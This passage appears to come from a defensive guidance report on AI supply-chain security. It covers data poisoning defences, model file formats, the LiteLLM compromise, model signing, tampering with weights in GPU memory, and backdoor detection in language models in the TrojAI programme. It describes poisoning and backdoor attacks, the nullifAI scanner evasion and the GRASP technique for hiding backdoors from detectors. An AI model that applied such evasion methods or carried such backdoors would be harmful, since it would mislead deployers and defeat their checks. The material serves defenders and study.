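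Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and tightened its rules on what could run in its clusters. It fixed the HDF5 problem in its own software, without needing a new version of the HDF5 library. The HDF Group, which maintains the format, notes in *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* that the feature dates from 1998 and worked as documented. The service had used its own access rights to open a stranger's file. The HDF Group has an obvious interest in this diagnosis, but it is useful to defenders because updating the library would not have stopped the attack. The group's executive director, Heber (2026), accepted that "working as designed" did not settle the matter and called for a safer mode for untrusted files.

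A team that opens other people's HDF5 files should therefore reject references to outside files unless it needs them, and should inspect any reference without following it. The HDF Group recommends the same policy for plugins and other kinds of link. The program that reads the data should have access to as few files as possible. Elastic, a security software company, also recommends watching for data-processing programs that unexpectedly start a command shell or downloader.

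The software that loads datasets also needs updates. MITRE's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) records a separate flaw in Hugging Face's widely used datasets library, in which a file name in a dataset's metadata could point outside the intended folder. The library's developers have patched the flaw.

### Scanning and filtering

While the data is in quarantine, scanners can check it for malware, embedded code, references to outside files, missing metadata and impossible values, such as a patient age of 300. People should then read a random sample from each supplier, because a random sample of the whole dataset could miss a small supplier. They should also read every example that has a rare label or comes from a new contributor. Reviewers will notice nonsense and obvious labelling errors, but they may approve a well-written example that teaches the model something harmful.

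Removing duplicates stops an attacker from gaining influence by pasting the same text many times. The agencies recommend fuzzy matching and clustering as well as hashes, because hashes miss near-duplicates that differ by only a few characters. A cluster is worth inspecting before it is deleted, since near-identical messages from apparently unrelated accounts may be evidence of an attack. The team should also check for records that appear in both the training and test data, which would make the model look better than it is. Deduplication is much less effective against an attacker who uses a language model to word every example differently.

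The agencies also recommend anomaly detection, which removes examples that look statistically unusual. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best missed more than half of them and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding every poisoned example with no false alarms. The poisoned examples were fluent, relevant to the subject and free of harmful content, so the filters had little to detect.

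Another approach is to discard the examples that the model learns most slowly, on the theory that it learns clean data faster. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried this on 10,000 examples, of which 1% were poisoned. Discarding half the data removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would have, and left roughly 50 poisoned examples among the remaining 5,000. The poison taught the model to refuse certain requests, which is easier to learn than writing an answer.

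Filters can catch crude poisoning. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an off-the-shelf quality classifier rejected every poisoned text, but the texts were undisguised. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoning could survive defences applied to the data, including having another model rewrite every answer. Filtering is worth doing because it requires few resources and stops careless attackers, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a capable attacker has not poisoned the data.

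Outlier removal can also damage a dataset. It can delete records of rare diseases and new kinds of fraud because they look unusual, and these may be the cases that a hospital or bank most needs its model to recognise. A specialist should review flagged records before they are deleted.

The agencies suggest adding clean data so that the model "forgets" the poison. This now looks like a weak defence, because Souly and colleagues later found that about 250 poisoned documents could be enough to compromise a model, whatever the size of the dataset.

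### Approving the data and locking the copy

Someone who did not collect the data should approve it, after seeing which checks the team ran, what it found and what it removed. This review catches skipped steps and unexplained exceptions. The approver can't see poisoned data that every earlier check missed, so they should record what the team tested and not call the dataset clean.

The approved copy then goes into storage where nobody can overwrite it. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only database in which any permanent change, even cropping an image, creates a new entry. The training software should verify the database's certificate before every run. If the check fails, the software should stop and staff should audit the whole database for changes. This protects against an intruder who uses stolen cloud credentials to try to alter a hundred examples after approval, but not against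 someone who controls the signing key or against poisoned data that was already there when the approver signed.

Organisations sometimes have to delete old or personal data, so storage cannot be fully permanent. Each deletion should create a new version of the dataset and a record of who removed what. New data, including user feedback, has to go through the same checks before it reaches the model.

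### Where full screening is practical

CPO Magazine's *CISA, NSA, FBI Issue New Guidelines on AI Data Security* argues that screening is practical for smaller, single-purpose systems, but that nobody can screen all the data a large language model needs. The agencies largely concede this, calling filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and saying that they can't yet prescribe precise methods.

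At one document a minute, a person would need about 18,000 years without a break to read Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated documents, but only 67 hours to read 4,000 fine-tuning examples. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand discharge letters can therefore have someone read every one, and two people could independently read the most sensitive ones. Millions of meter readings are too many for people to read, but software can check each value against physical limits and neighbouring readings.

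The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled datasets properly not to use them for now. This advice is sensible for a deployer's own training, but it doesn't cover the web data a downloaded model was already trained on. The deployer can only ask the developer to explain how it filtered that data and to provide test results showing how well the filters worked.

### Training on separate slices and taking a vote

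Another kind of defence limits the damage from poisoned data that gets through. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its slice.

The winning margin shows how many poisoned examples the result can withstand. Suppose the leading answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*. In the worst case, one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of one model and switches its vote from the leader to the runner-up. The leader loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the margin shrinks by two. After *p* poisoned examples, all in different slices, the leader has at least *a* − *p* votes and the runner-up at most *b* + *p*. The leader is certain to win as long as

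*a* − *p* > *b* + *p*, which means *p* < (*a* − *b*) / 2.

For example, a bank could divide 51,000 payment records into 51 slices of about 1,000 and train a fraud model on each. If 36 models classify a new payment as genuine and 15 as fraudulent, adding up to 10 records would not change the result, because each added record can change at most one model's vote. Ten could narrow the vote to 26 against 25, and an eleventh could reverse it.

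Changing a record counts as two alterations because it means removing one record and adding another, possibly in a different slice. The bank's result can therefore withstand only five changed records. The calculation also applies to a dataset that may already be poisoned. If attackers added no more than 10 records, models trained without them would have given the same answer.

The guarantee holds only if the bank assigns each record to a slice using a hash or similar function of the record itself, so that adding one record does not move others. Training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random settings. The guarantee applies to each answer separately. If the models split 26 to 25 on a payment, that answer has no protection, and the bank might send such cases to a person.

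Each model sees less data, which makes it less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three sets of images:

| Training images | Slices | Accuracy without an attack | Added or removed images that at least half the test results can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
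| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

More slices raise the maximum possible margin, but on the photographs and traffic signs they weakened the models so much that both the accuracy and the guarantee fell. Handwritten digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 20 examples.

Slicing loses much less accuracy if the organisation trusts its images and worries only about the labels. All the models can then learn general features from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be sliced. On the same photographs, this method was 89.0% accurate with 1,000 slices, and its predictions for at least half of the test images could withstand 392 changed training labels. It would suit a hospital that trusts its own scans but pays a contractor to label them.

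Training many models need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each model smaller as they added more. On 1.28 million images, a single model took 5.3 hours to train and 16 smaller ones took 2.9 hours in total. Classifying images was slower with the 16 because every model has to process every input. Classifying 50,000 images took 14.8 seconds with the single model and 119.4 seconds with the 16, or 77.9 seconds when the 16 processed the images in larger batches.

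Researchers have since tightened the guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains several models on each example, following a fixed plan. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the models to calculate the most harm that false labels could do.

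Even so, the guarantee covers far fewer poisoned examples than researchers have used in demonstrated attacks. Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor with 100 poisoned traces among about 4,000. To guarantee an answer against 100 poisoned traces, a developer would need more than 200 models that all agreed. Each model would be trained on about 20 traces, which is probably too few to produce a useful agent.

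Voting may work better in practice than the guarantee suggests, because a real attacker usually needs more than one example to control a model. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested this on a language model with about 1 billion parameters. The attack used poisoned preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers used in fine-tuning, to push a chosen subject into the model's responses. When the subject was Starbucks and 10% of the data was poisoned, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.6% of the time against 20 models voting on each token. However, the deployer has to run all 20 models to produce each token.

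## Recording components and checking that model files are authentic

When a supplier announces that somebody has tampered with a model or library, a deployer needs to know quickly whether it runs the affected version, and can look this up in its AIBOM. NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies also ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), the equivalent list for ordinary software.

The software list alone can be very long. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects that could together make up an AI system. The projects listed 4,664 packages that they used directly, and those packages led to 11,508 indirect ones. Nobody can maintain such a list by hand, so the tools that build the system have to generate it. People still have to record the data, the approvals and the reasons for choosing each model.

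AI systems also contain dependencies that no installer tracks. An adapter, a small file of extra weights produced by fine-tuning, works properly only with the model it was trained on. A search index works only with the model that converted its documents into numbers. If someone replaces either model, the system may keep running but give worse answers, so an AIBOM should record these pairings.

### A filled-in example

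The entries below are for an invented hospital system that drafts discharge letters.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and owner | Discharge-letter drafting, version 3; clinical informatics team |
| Base model | Example-8B, release 2.1, fixed commit; publisher's name and licence |
| Model files | Four safetensors files, tokenizer and configuration, with a hash for each; signature verified on 3 November 2026 |
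| Base model's training data | Web pages and licensed books; publisher does not disclose the full list |
| Fine-tuning | Adapter 5, trained on 3,900 letters (dataset version 12, with hash); use only with Example-8B 2.1 |
| Retrieved documents | Hospital drug list, October snapshot; name and version of the model that indexed it |
| Software | Model server 0.9.2; attached SBOM lists every direct and indirect package with its hash |
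| Hardware | Two servers; processor, driver and firmware versions |
| Tests and limits | Link to test results; not approved for children's wards |
| Approval | Name of approver, date and next review |

The incomplete entry on training data is still useful because a reviewer can see from it that the hospital asked and did not get a full answer. If the field were blank, the reviewer could not tell whether the hospital had asked.

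CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats for such lists. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. It treats a model as another component, like a library, and attaches a description of its architecture, training data, test results and limitations. The same file can list known vulnerabilities, so a security team can often use it with tools it already has. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and began as a way to track software licences. Its third version has separate entries for models and datasets and links them with relationships such as "trained on", which makes it easier to find every model that used a bad dataset. But the international standard for SPDX, ISO/IEC 5962, covers an older version with no AI entries. A buyer whose contract requires "SPDX" without a version number could therefore receive a list that leaves out the datasets.

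Either format can hold most of the hospital's entries, though approvals and pairings may need custom fields. A deployer should normally accept the format its suppliers already produce, because converting between formats can lose information.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, consider AIBOMs still immature as records of security and provenance. They propose combining AIBOMs with machine-readable vulnerability records, so that a warning about one model carries over to models fine-tuned from it.

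### Model files that run code

Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can call other functions. A malicious file can therefore start a program as soon as somebody loads it. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has traditionally saved checkpoints with pickle. Joblib, which is common for small predictive models such as a bank's credit-scoring model, also uses pickle, and its documentation warns against ever loading files from untrusted sources.

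Safetensors is a weights-only format. Each file starts with a header that gives the name, number type and shape of every block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The loading software copies the weights into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to run. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend weights-only formats wherever possible and note that they rarely have significant downsides. These formats do not protect against a backdoor learned in training, because it is stored in the weights.

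If a model is available only as a pickle file, the deployer can load it on an isolated machine with a setting that accepts weights and rejects other instructions, then save it as safetensors. PyTorch has used this setting by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. That version also fixed a flaw that let a crafted file run code even with the setting on.

### Custom code and repository names

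A model repository can contain harmful code even if the weights are harmless. Some models have designs that the standard libraries do not support, so their publishers supply Python files to load them. If a developer sets the trust_remote_code option in Hugging Face's Transformers library, the library downloads and runs this code. A deployer that needs such a model should read the code and pin the repository to a specific commit (a saved state of its files). Without the pin, the library could download code that the publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, changed after the review.

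Attackers can also copy a well-known model's description into a repository with a similar name. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository appeared on Hugging Face. A hash copied from the fake page would match the fake file. The safest approach is to follow a link to the repository from the publisher's own website and record the repository's full name, including the account, in the AIBOM.

If a publisher deletes or renames its account and the platform lets a stranger register the old name, software that still requests the model by that name may receive the stranger's files, even if the first download was done carefully. Pinning a commit protects against this because the new repository will not contain the old commit, so the download will fail. An organisation that keeps its own copy does not have to download the model again.

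Agents add another kind of component called "skills", which are packages of instructions and code. An agent can select a skill by itself, so malicious code may run without anybody deciding to open it. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reported that Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a registry for the OpenClaw agent, and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single operation. Organisations should therefore record skills in the AIBOM and require the same approval for them as for other software.

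### What scanners miss

Model scanners search files for known patterns of instructions that loading a model should not require, such as opening a network connection. Attackers can evade them. In a technique called nullifAI, attackers put malicious code at the beginning of a pickle file and compressed the file in a format that Hugging Face's scanner could not handle. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research on payloads that evade current scanners and on configuration files that cause code to run without any change to the model file.

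Scanners raise false alarms too. The Next Web reported that Protect AI, one of Hugging Face's scanning partners, had examined more than 4 million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar total as 4 million scans of 1.4 million repositories, which would put the share of affected models nearer 4% than 1%. But "suspicious" covers far more than malware, and a scanner added by another partner, JFrog, eliminated 96% of the false positives. These figures fall well short of supporting the article's conclusion that the repositories are "comprehensively compromised".

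Code can also be hidden in pieces among a model's weights. The agencies suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, which changes the weights and may break up hidden code, but often reduces performance. This also changes the file's hash, so the deployer should verify the original first and record a new hash for the result. The agencies caution that it can be hard to verify how well security tools for models work. A hospital or bank could test a scanner on harmless sample files that imitate known tricks before relying on it.

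### How flagged models spread

Warnings on a model's page do not stop people from using it. In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues searched for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged. They found 3,757 (22.1%) in code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects. In another search, they found flagged models in 1,239 public applications on Hugging Face. Developers had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones.

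The model named most often in the code was a small test model that Hugging Face uses for automatic checks, so a mention does not always mean that a product depends on the model. A better example of a model that projects depend on is distilbert-student, a sentiment classifier that had about 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects, some of them well established. Scanners had flagged its pickle file. Of 24 models fine-tuned from it, only four had moved to safetensors.

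The team then looked at how 1,156 Python files used the flagged models. Its software searched for recurring patterns in the code and found none that included a check of the model's hash or origin. This method can miss checks that only a few developers perform or that happen outside the Python code. Still, the result suggests that most projects rely on the library's defaults for safety.

For the most common libraries, the team found 553 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported weakness. In 272 of them, the loading function had no setting to prevent unsafe pickle instructions. In another 261, the function had such a setting, but the developer had left it out or switched it off. Separately, 48 places allowed the publisher's own code to run.

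These counts probably overstate the danger on an up-to-date machine, because PyTorch now defaults to the safe behaviour when code omits the setting. The authors also caution that not every instance is exploitable. However, their search missed models that a project names in a configuration file or downloads by other means, and they say their estimate of how widely flagged models have spread is probably a lower bound. Deployers therefore have good reason to search their own code for loading functions and check the settings of each one.

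### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that passes requests from an organisation's software to different AI providers. It often holds the access keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the package. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to an earlier compromise of a security tool.

The tool was Trivy, an open-source scanner that many projects run automatically whenever they build their software. In late February, an attacker stole an access token from Trivy's build system. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, replaced the credentials but not all at once, and some stayed valid. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the still-valid credentials to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code. The normal scan still ran afterwards, so users saw nothing unusual.

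LiteLLM's build process ran the altered scanner, which stole the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. TeamPCP then uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed 13 minutes later by 1.82.8. Version 1.82.7 stole credentials when LiteLLM's proxy started, while 1.82.8 stole them whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

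The attack was discovered because a bug in the malicious code made it start so many copies of itself that computers ran out of memory. A researcher noticed this while testing a plugin that had installed LiteLLM indirectly. PyPI blocked both versions about three hours after publication. Trend Micro thinks the theft could have continued for days or weeks without the bug. The Next Web reported that 500,000 credentials may have been exposed, but Trend Micro knew of no confirmed case of the attackers using them. The malicious code did not attempt to alter models.

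Pinning would have protected most users. A pin restricts the installer to one exact version of a package, preferably identified by its hash. A project pinned to an earlier LiteLLM release would not have installed either malicious version. Pins also have to cover packages installed indirectly, because many people received LiteLLM through another tool.

The attackers had moved Trivy's version labels, so only a pin to the commit's hash would have kept the old code. Checking LiteLLM's download against the hash on PyPI would not have helped, because the attackers had published through the project's real account and the hash would have matched.

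Pinned software does not receive security fixes until somebody updates the pinned version. Trend Micro recommends a quarantine period before adopting a new release. Attackers also compromised PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, for 42 minutes that spring, and a password manager's command-line tool for 90 minutes. Waiting a day would have avoided both, along with the compromised LiteLLM versions. The delay works only if other people install the release sooner and notice the problem, and urgent security fixes need an exception.

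### Signing a model step by step

A large model may consist of dozens of files, and an attacker needs to change only one. OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, therefore covers the whole set with one signature. The procedure has five steps:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file, including the configuration, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and any loader code as well as the weights.
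2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and publishes the signature in a separate file, so the model files do not change.
4. The deployer checks the signature against the identity or public key it expects, which it has obtained separately from the download.
5. It hashes the files it received and compares them with the manifest. If a file is missing, changed or unexpected, the software refuses to load the model.

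The fourth step is easy to get wrong. An attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key, so a valid signature doesn't show that a model is authentic unless the software also checks whose signature it is.

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled the expected key signed the manifest, and matching hashes prove that the deployer's files are the ones the manifest lists. Neither check proves that the publisher kept the key safe, trained the model on clean data or described it accurately. An old release with a known fault will still pass both checks, so the deployer has to check separately that the version is still approved.

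NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. However, a signature protects only people who check it, and Nguyen and colleagues found no common pattern of checking. They also point out that models have no mature equivalent of the audit tools that warn developers about known vulnerabilities in Python packages.

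Even if the publisher has not signed a model, a deployer can test it, then hash the files, sign its own manifest and put the approved version in an internal registry, as NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend. Production machines then load models only from that registry. The deployer's signature shows that the files are the ones it tested, but not who made the model.

### Recording how a file was built

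Signing a finished file leaves open how somebody made it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording this, with three build levels above zero:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the file was built, which need not be signed | Catches mistakes and missing information |
| Build 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Reveals changes made after the build |
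| Build 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | Makes it much harder to forge the record during a build |

Such records could have helped with LiteLLM, where attackers bypassed the usual release process and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI. Those versions would have failed the check if the project had normally supplied a signed build record and users' software had required one. An attacker who took over the build service itself might still have passed the check.

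The framework is less suited to models than to ordinary software. Two people using the same source code and tools can often build identical copies of a program and compare their hashes. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend such reproducible builds for models too, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that training does not produce exactly the same weights each time. A checkpoint's hash therefore cannot confirm that the publisher trained it as the record describes. A bank may be able to reproduce a small credit model exactly if it fixes every setting, but an outsider could not do this for a large language model.

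Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that SLSA and in-toto, a related system for signed records, cannot properly represent a model's ancestry. One model may combine several others from different organisations, each trained on its own data. A high SLSA level is good evidence about the build service, but a deployer should not treat it as a full history of the model.

### Tampering after verification

Once the software has checked the files, it copies the weights into the memory of the server and its graphics processors (GPUs). A program or device with enough access can change the weights there, and the files on disk will still match their hashes. Eclypsium, a security company, calls this an "integrity gap" in a report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

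Eclypsium published the research on 29 October 2026, and its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes it as joint work with NVIDIA. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) described two demonstrations in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says that such an attack can take less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

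The demonstrations are good evidence that the attack works for someone who already has deep access to the machine, but they give little indication of how easily an attacker could get that access. NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks this route. Eclypsium sells products for checking firmware and hardware, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the risk, but two independent hardware specialists endorsed its findings. Eclypsium also says the method is not limited to NVIDIA's equipment.

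Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Firmware, the software built into devices, runs below these. Many servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely. Eclypsium (2026) warns in *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* that an attacker who controls this layer can make the protections above it ineffective.

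*Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory to corrupt its answers. The two researchers, whose company, Stealthium, sells a product that detects this kind of attack, say that security tools that monitor only the main processor miss it. If a compromised package like LiteLLM ran in the same program as a model, it could alter the model this way as well as steal passwords.

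Attackers can also change a model through the software that serves it. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) described how researchers used a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, since patched, to reach Ollama, a program that runs models locally, and make lasting changes to a model's behaviour. A hash check at installation cannot detect later changes, so the software should check the files every time it loads them. Restarting from verified files also removes changes that exist only in memory, though compromised firmware could reintroduce them.

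Some hardware attacks are much cruder. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes how researchers flipped individual bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 processor and cut a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal this damage, as it would with crude data poisoning.

For hardware, the agencies recommend accepting only signed drivers and firmware, using verified boot (which checks the software as a machine starts), and putting management controllers on a separate network with their own logins. A deployer that rents its servers cannot do most of this itself and should ask the provider for evidence that these measures are in place.

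### Hardware attestation

Attestation, a signed report of what a machine is running, can supply some of that evidence. The machine computes hashes of its firmware and software as it starts, then signs them with a key protected by the processor. A verification service on another machine checks the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list.

In a design that NVIDIA describes, the model's files stay encrypted until this check succeeds and the verification service releases the key. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and whose memory it encrypts. An intruder who controls the host's operating system should therefore be unable to read or alter the weights. This fixes much of the weakness that Eclypsium demonstrated.

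It does not protect against everything inside the environment. If the approved software includes a malicious Python package, the hashes will match and the package will run next to the decrypted model. The approved list therefore depends on the AIBOM, the pins and the earlier checks. Somebody also has to update the list after every change to the firmware or drivers, or legitimate machines will fail the check.

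This work seems difficult in practice. VentureBeat reported a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. In the survey, 18% of organisations used trusted execution environments or similar protection in production, and 57% were testing them. 84% of respondents had problems validating attestation.

Someone with physical access to the server may be able to forge the report. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes TEE.fail, an attack that can extract the signing key from Intel processors and also defeats AMD's and NVIDIA's equivalent protections. The attacker can then tamper with the model while the server still reports that it is secure. A bank that rents servers can use attestation to guard against remote intruders, but it still has to trust the people who can open the machines.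 Its contract should cover who those people are and how the provider supervises them.

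## Testing a third-party model for hidden behaviour

A model can pass every check on its files and hardware and still have a backdoor, because it may have learned one from poisoned data before its developer signed it.

Accuracy tests rarely reveal a backdoor. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned matching clean models on the same data without the poison. Average scores on four standard benchmarks differed by at most about 2.5% between the backdoored and clean models. Scores on one benchmark, a truthfulness test, differed by up to 10%, and the team suggests treating such shifts as a warning sign. However, a deployer could see the shift only by comparing the model with a matching clean one, which deployers seldom have.

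### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a hospital tests a triage model on 3,000 scans drawn at random from its records and finds no serious errors. If the model's true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

If no test produces an error, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the hospital would need 30,000 tests without an error. A single error in the original 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

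The calculation assumes that the test scans resemble the scans the model will receive in use, and that whoever checks the answers notices every serious error. It does not cover scans from a machine the hospital buys next year. At a hospital that takes 200,000 scans a year, even a rate of 0.1% could mean 200 serious errors.

The result provides almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one scan in a million, the chance that 3,000 random scans include it is about 0.3%. The model could fail on every scan containing the trigger and still have an overall error rate of 0.0001%, far below the limit. An attacker who can add the trigger to chosen scans doesn't have to wait for it to appear by chance.

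Finding a backdoor's trigger by guessing is impractical unless the trigger is very short. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token sequences, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about a billion years. Detection methods therefore look for signs that a backdoor leaves in the weights, or use the model's responses to narrow the search.

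### Weight analysis

The largest trial of these methods was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. In the programme, "Trojan" means a backdoor. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways of finding a backdoor in a trained model.

Weight analysis examines a model's parameters without running the model. The investigator first collects reference models of the same design, some clean and some with planted backdoors. Software then summarises each layer's weights with statistics such as their average, extremes and spread, and a classifier learns to use these statistics to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The classifier then scores the suspect model. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change what the model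 computes, so the software has to either sort the weights first or use statistics that do not depend on their order.

The method is fast, taking about ten minutes to evaluate all the models in one round on malware detectors. But it needs suitable reference models, and it works less well on larger models, which can store a backdoor as many tiny changes spread over several layers. A bank could train a few hundred small fraud-detection models for reference, but not a few hundred language models with billions of parameters.

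### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad outcome to an input that causes it. For a model that classifies images, the usual steps are:

1. Choose a suspected outcome, such as "not urgent", and collect clean images that should get a different answer.
2. Put the same random patch on all of them.
3. Calculate how small changes to the patch would affect the model's answers, and adjust it to make the chosen outcome more likely. A penalty keeps the patch small.
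4. Repeat the search for every other outcome.
5. If one outcome needs an unusually small patch, test that patch on fresh images. A high success rate suggests a backdoor.

The method relies on the fact that a small alteration can change a backdoored model's answer on many different images, whereas a clean model usually requires a large one.

Each search takes a lot of computing. When TrojAI moved to models that locate objects in pictures, several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, although the time limit was ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut the scanning time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising searches.

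Text is harder because words can't be adjusted gradually the way colours can. One of the Purdue team's methods replaces each unknown word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts those. Another, BAIT, searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger. It tries each token as the start of a reply and checks whether the model then continues with the same words, with high confidence, whatever the prompt. This works if the attacker has trained the model to output a fixed phrase, but it is much less suited to a backdoor that produces different text each time, such as subtly insecure code.

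Attackers can adapt to these methods too. Researchers in the programme developed a training technique called GRASP that let backdoors escape such searches.

### What TrojAI found

NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models for the trials, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from small networks for spotting malware to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each round, the research teams received some labelled models to develop their detectors on. They submitted the detectors to NIST, which ran them without internet access on models the teams had never seen. Teams could submit about twice a day, which gave them a chance to tune a detector to the test models, so NIST kept a third set of models to check for this. The trial results are stronger evidence than most published results, where the inventors of a method also choose the test.

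The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUC of 1. The table shows the range of AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for one team that used weight analysis and three that used trigger inversion or related methods.

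| Type of model | Weight analysis (AUC) | Trigger inversion and related methods (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Not in this comparison | 0.61–0.93 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Text classification, question answering and similar tasks | 0.95 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds | 0.95–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Malware and network security | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
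| Large language models | Not in this comparison | 1.00 |

Most rows combine rounds of different difficulty, so they don't show which method is better. The object detection figures include one direct comparison, in which trigger inversion scored 0.93 and weight analysis 0.75.

The perfect score on large language models is weak evidence because that round had only 12 test models. Each backdoor linked one fixed phrase to another, and training had made the phrases so familiar that the model would complete them from the first word. Given "mercury", for example, a model would continue with "laboratory thermometer". Reese and colleagues call these backdoors very easy to detect. The evaluators later made a harder set, in which the trigger caused the model to answer correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product. The scores for trigger inversion do not include that set.

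A high AUC also doesn't mean most alarms are real. Suppose one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoors while wrongly flagging 10% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it would catch nine of the ten backdoors and raise 999 false alarms. In TrojAI, where half the models had backdoors, nine in ten of the same scanner's alarms would have been real. A deployer should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate and should ask the vendor for the scanner's false alarm rate on clean models.

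Detectors often failed when the teams moved them from one field to another, such as from images to language, and adapting them took substantial work. Transfer within a field could go better, and a detector for simulated agents still scored 0.98 in new environments without tuning. A hospital buying a scanner for a language model should ask for results on language models of similar size, since good results on image classifiers are weak evidence that the scanner will work.

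### "Natural" trojans

Some clean models behave as if they had a backdoor. A model may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and an attacker who noticed this could exploit it without tampering with the training. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans.

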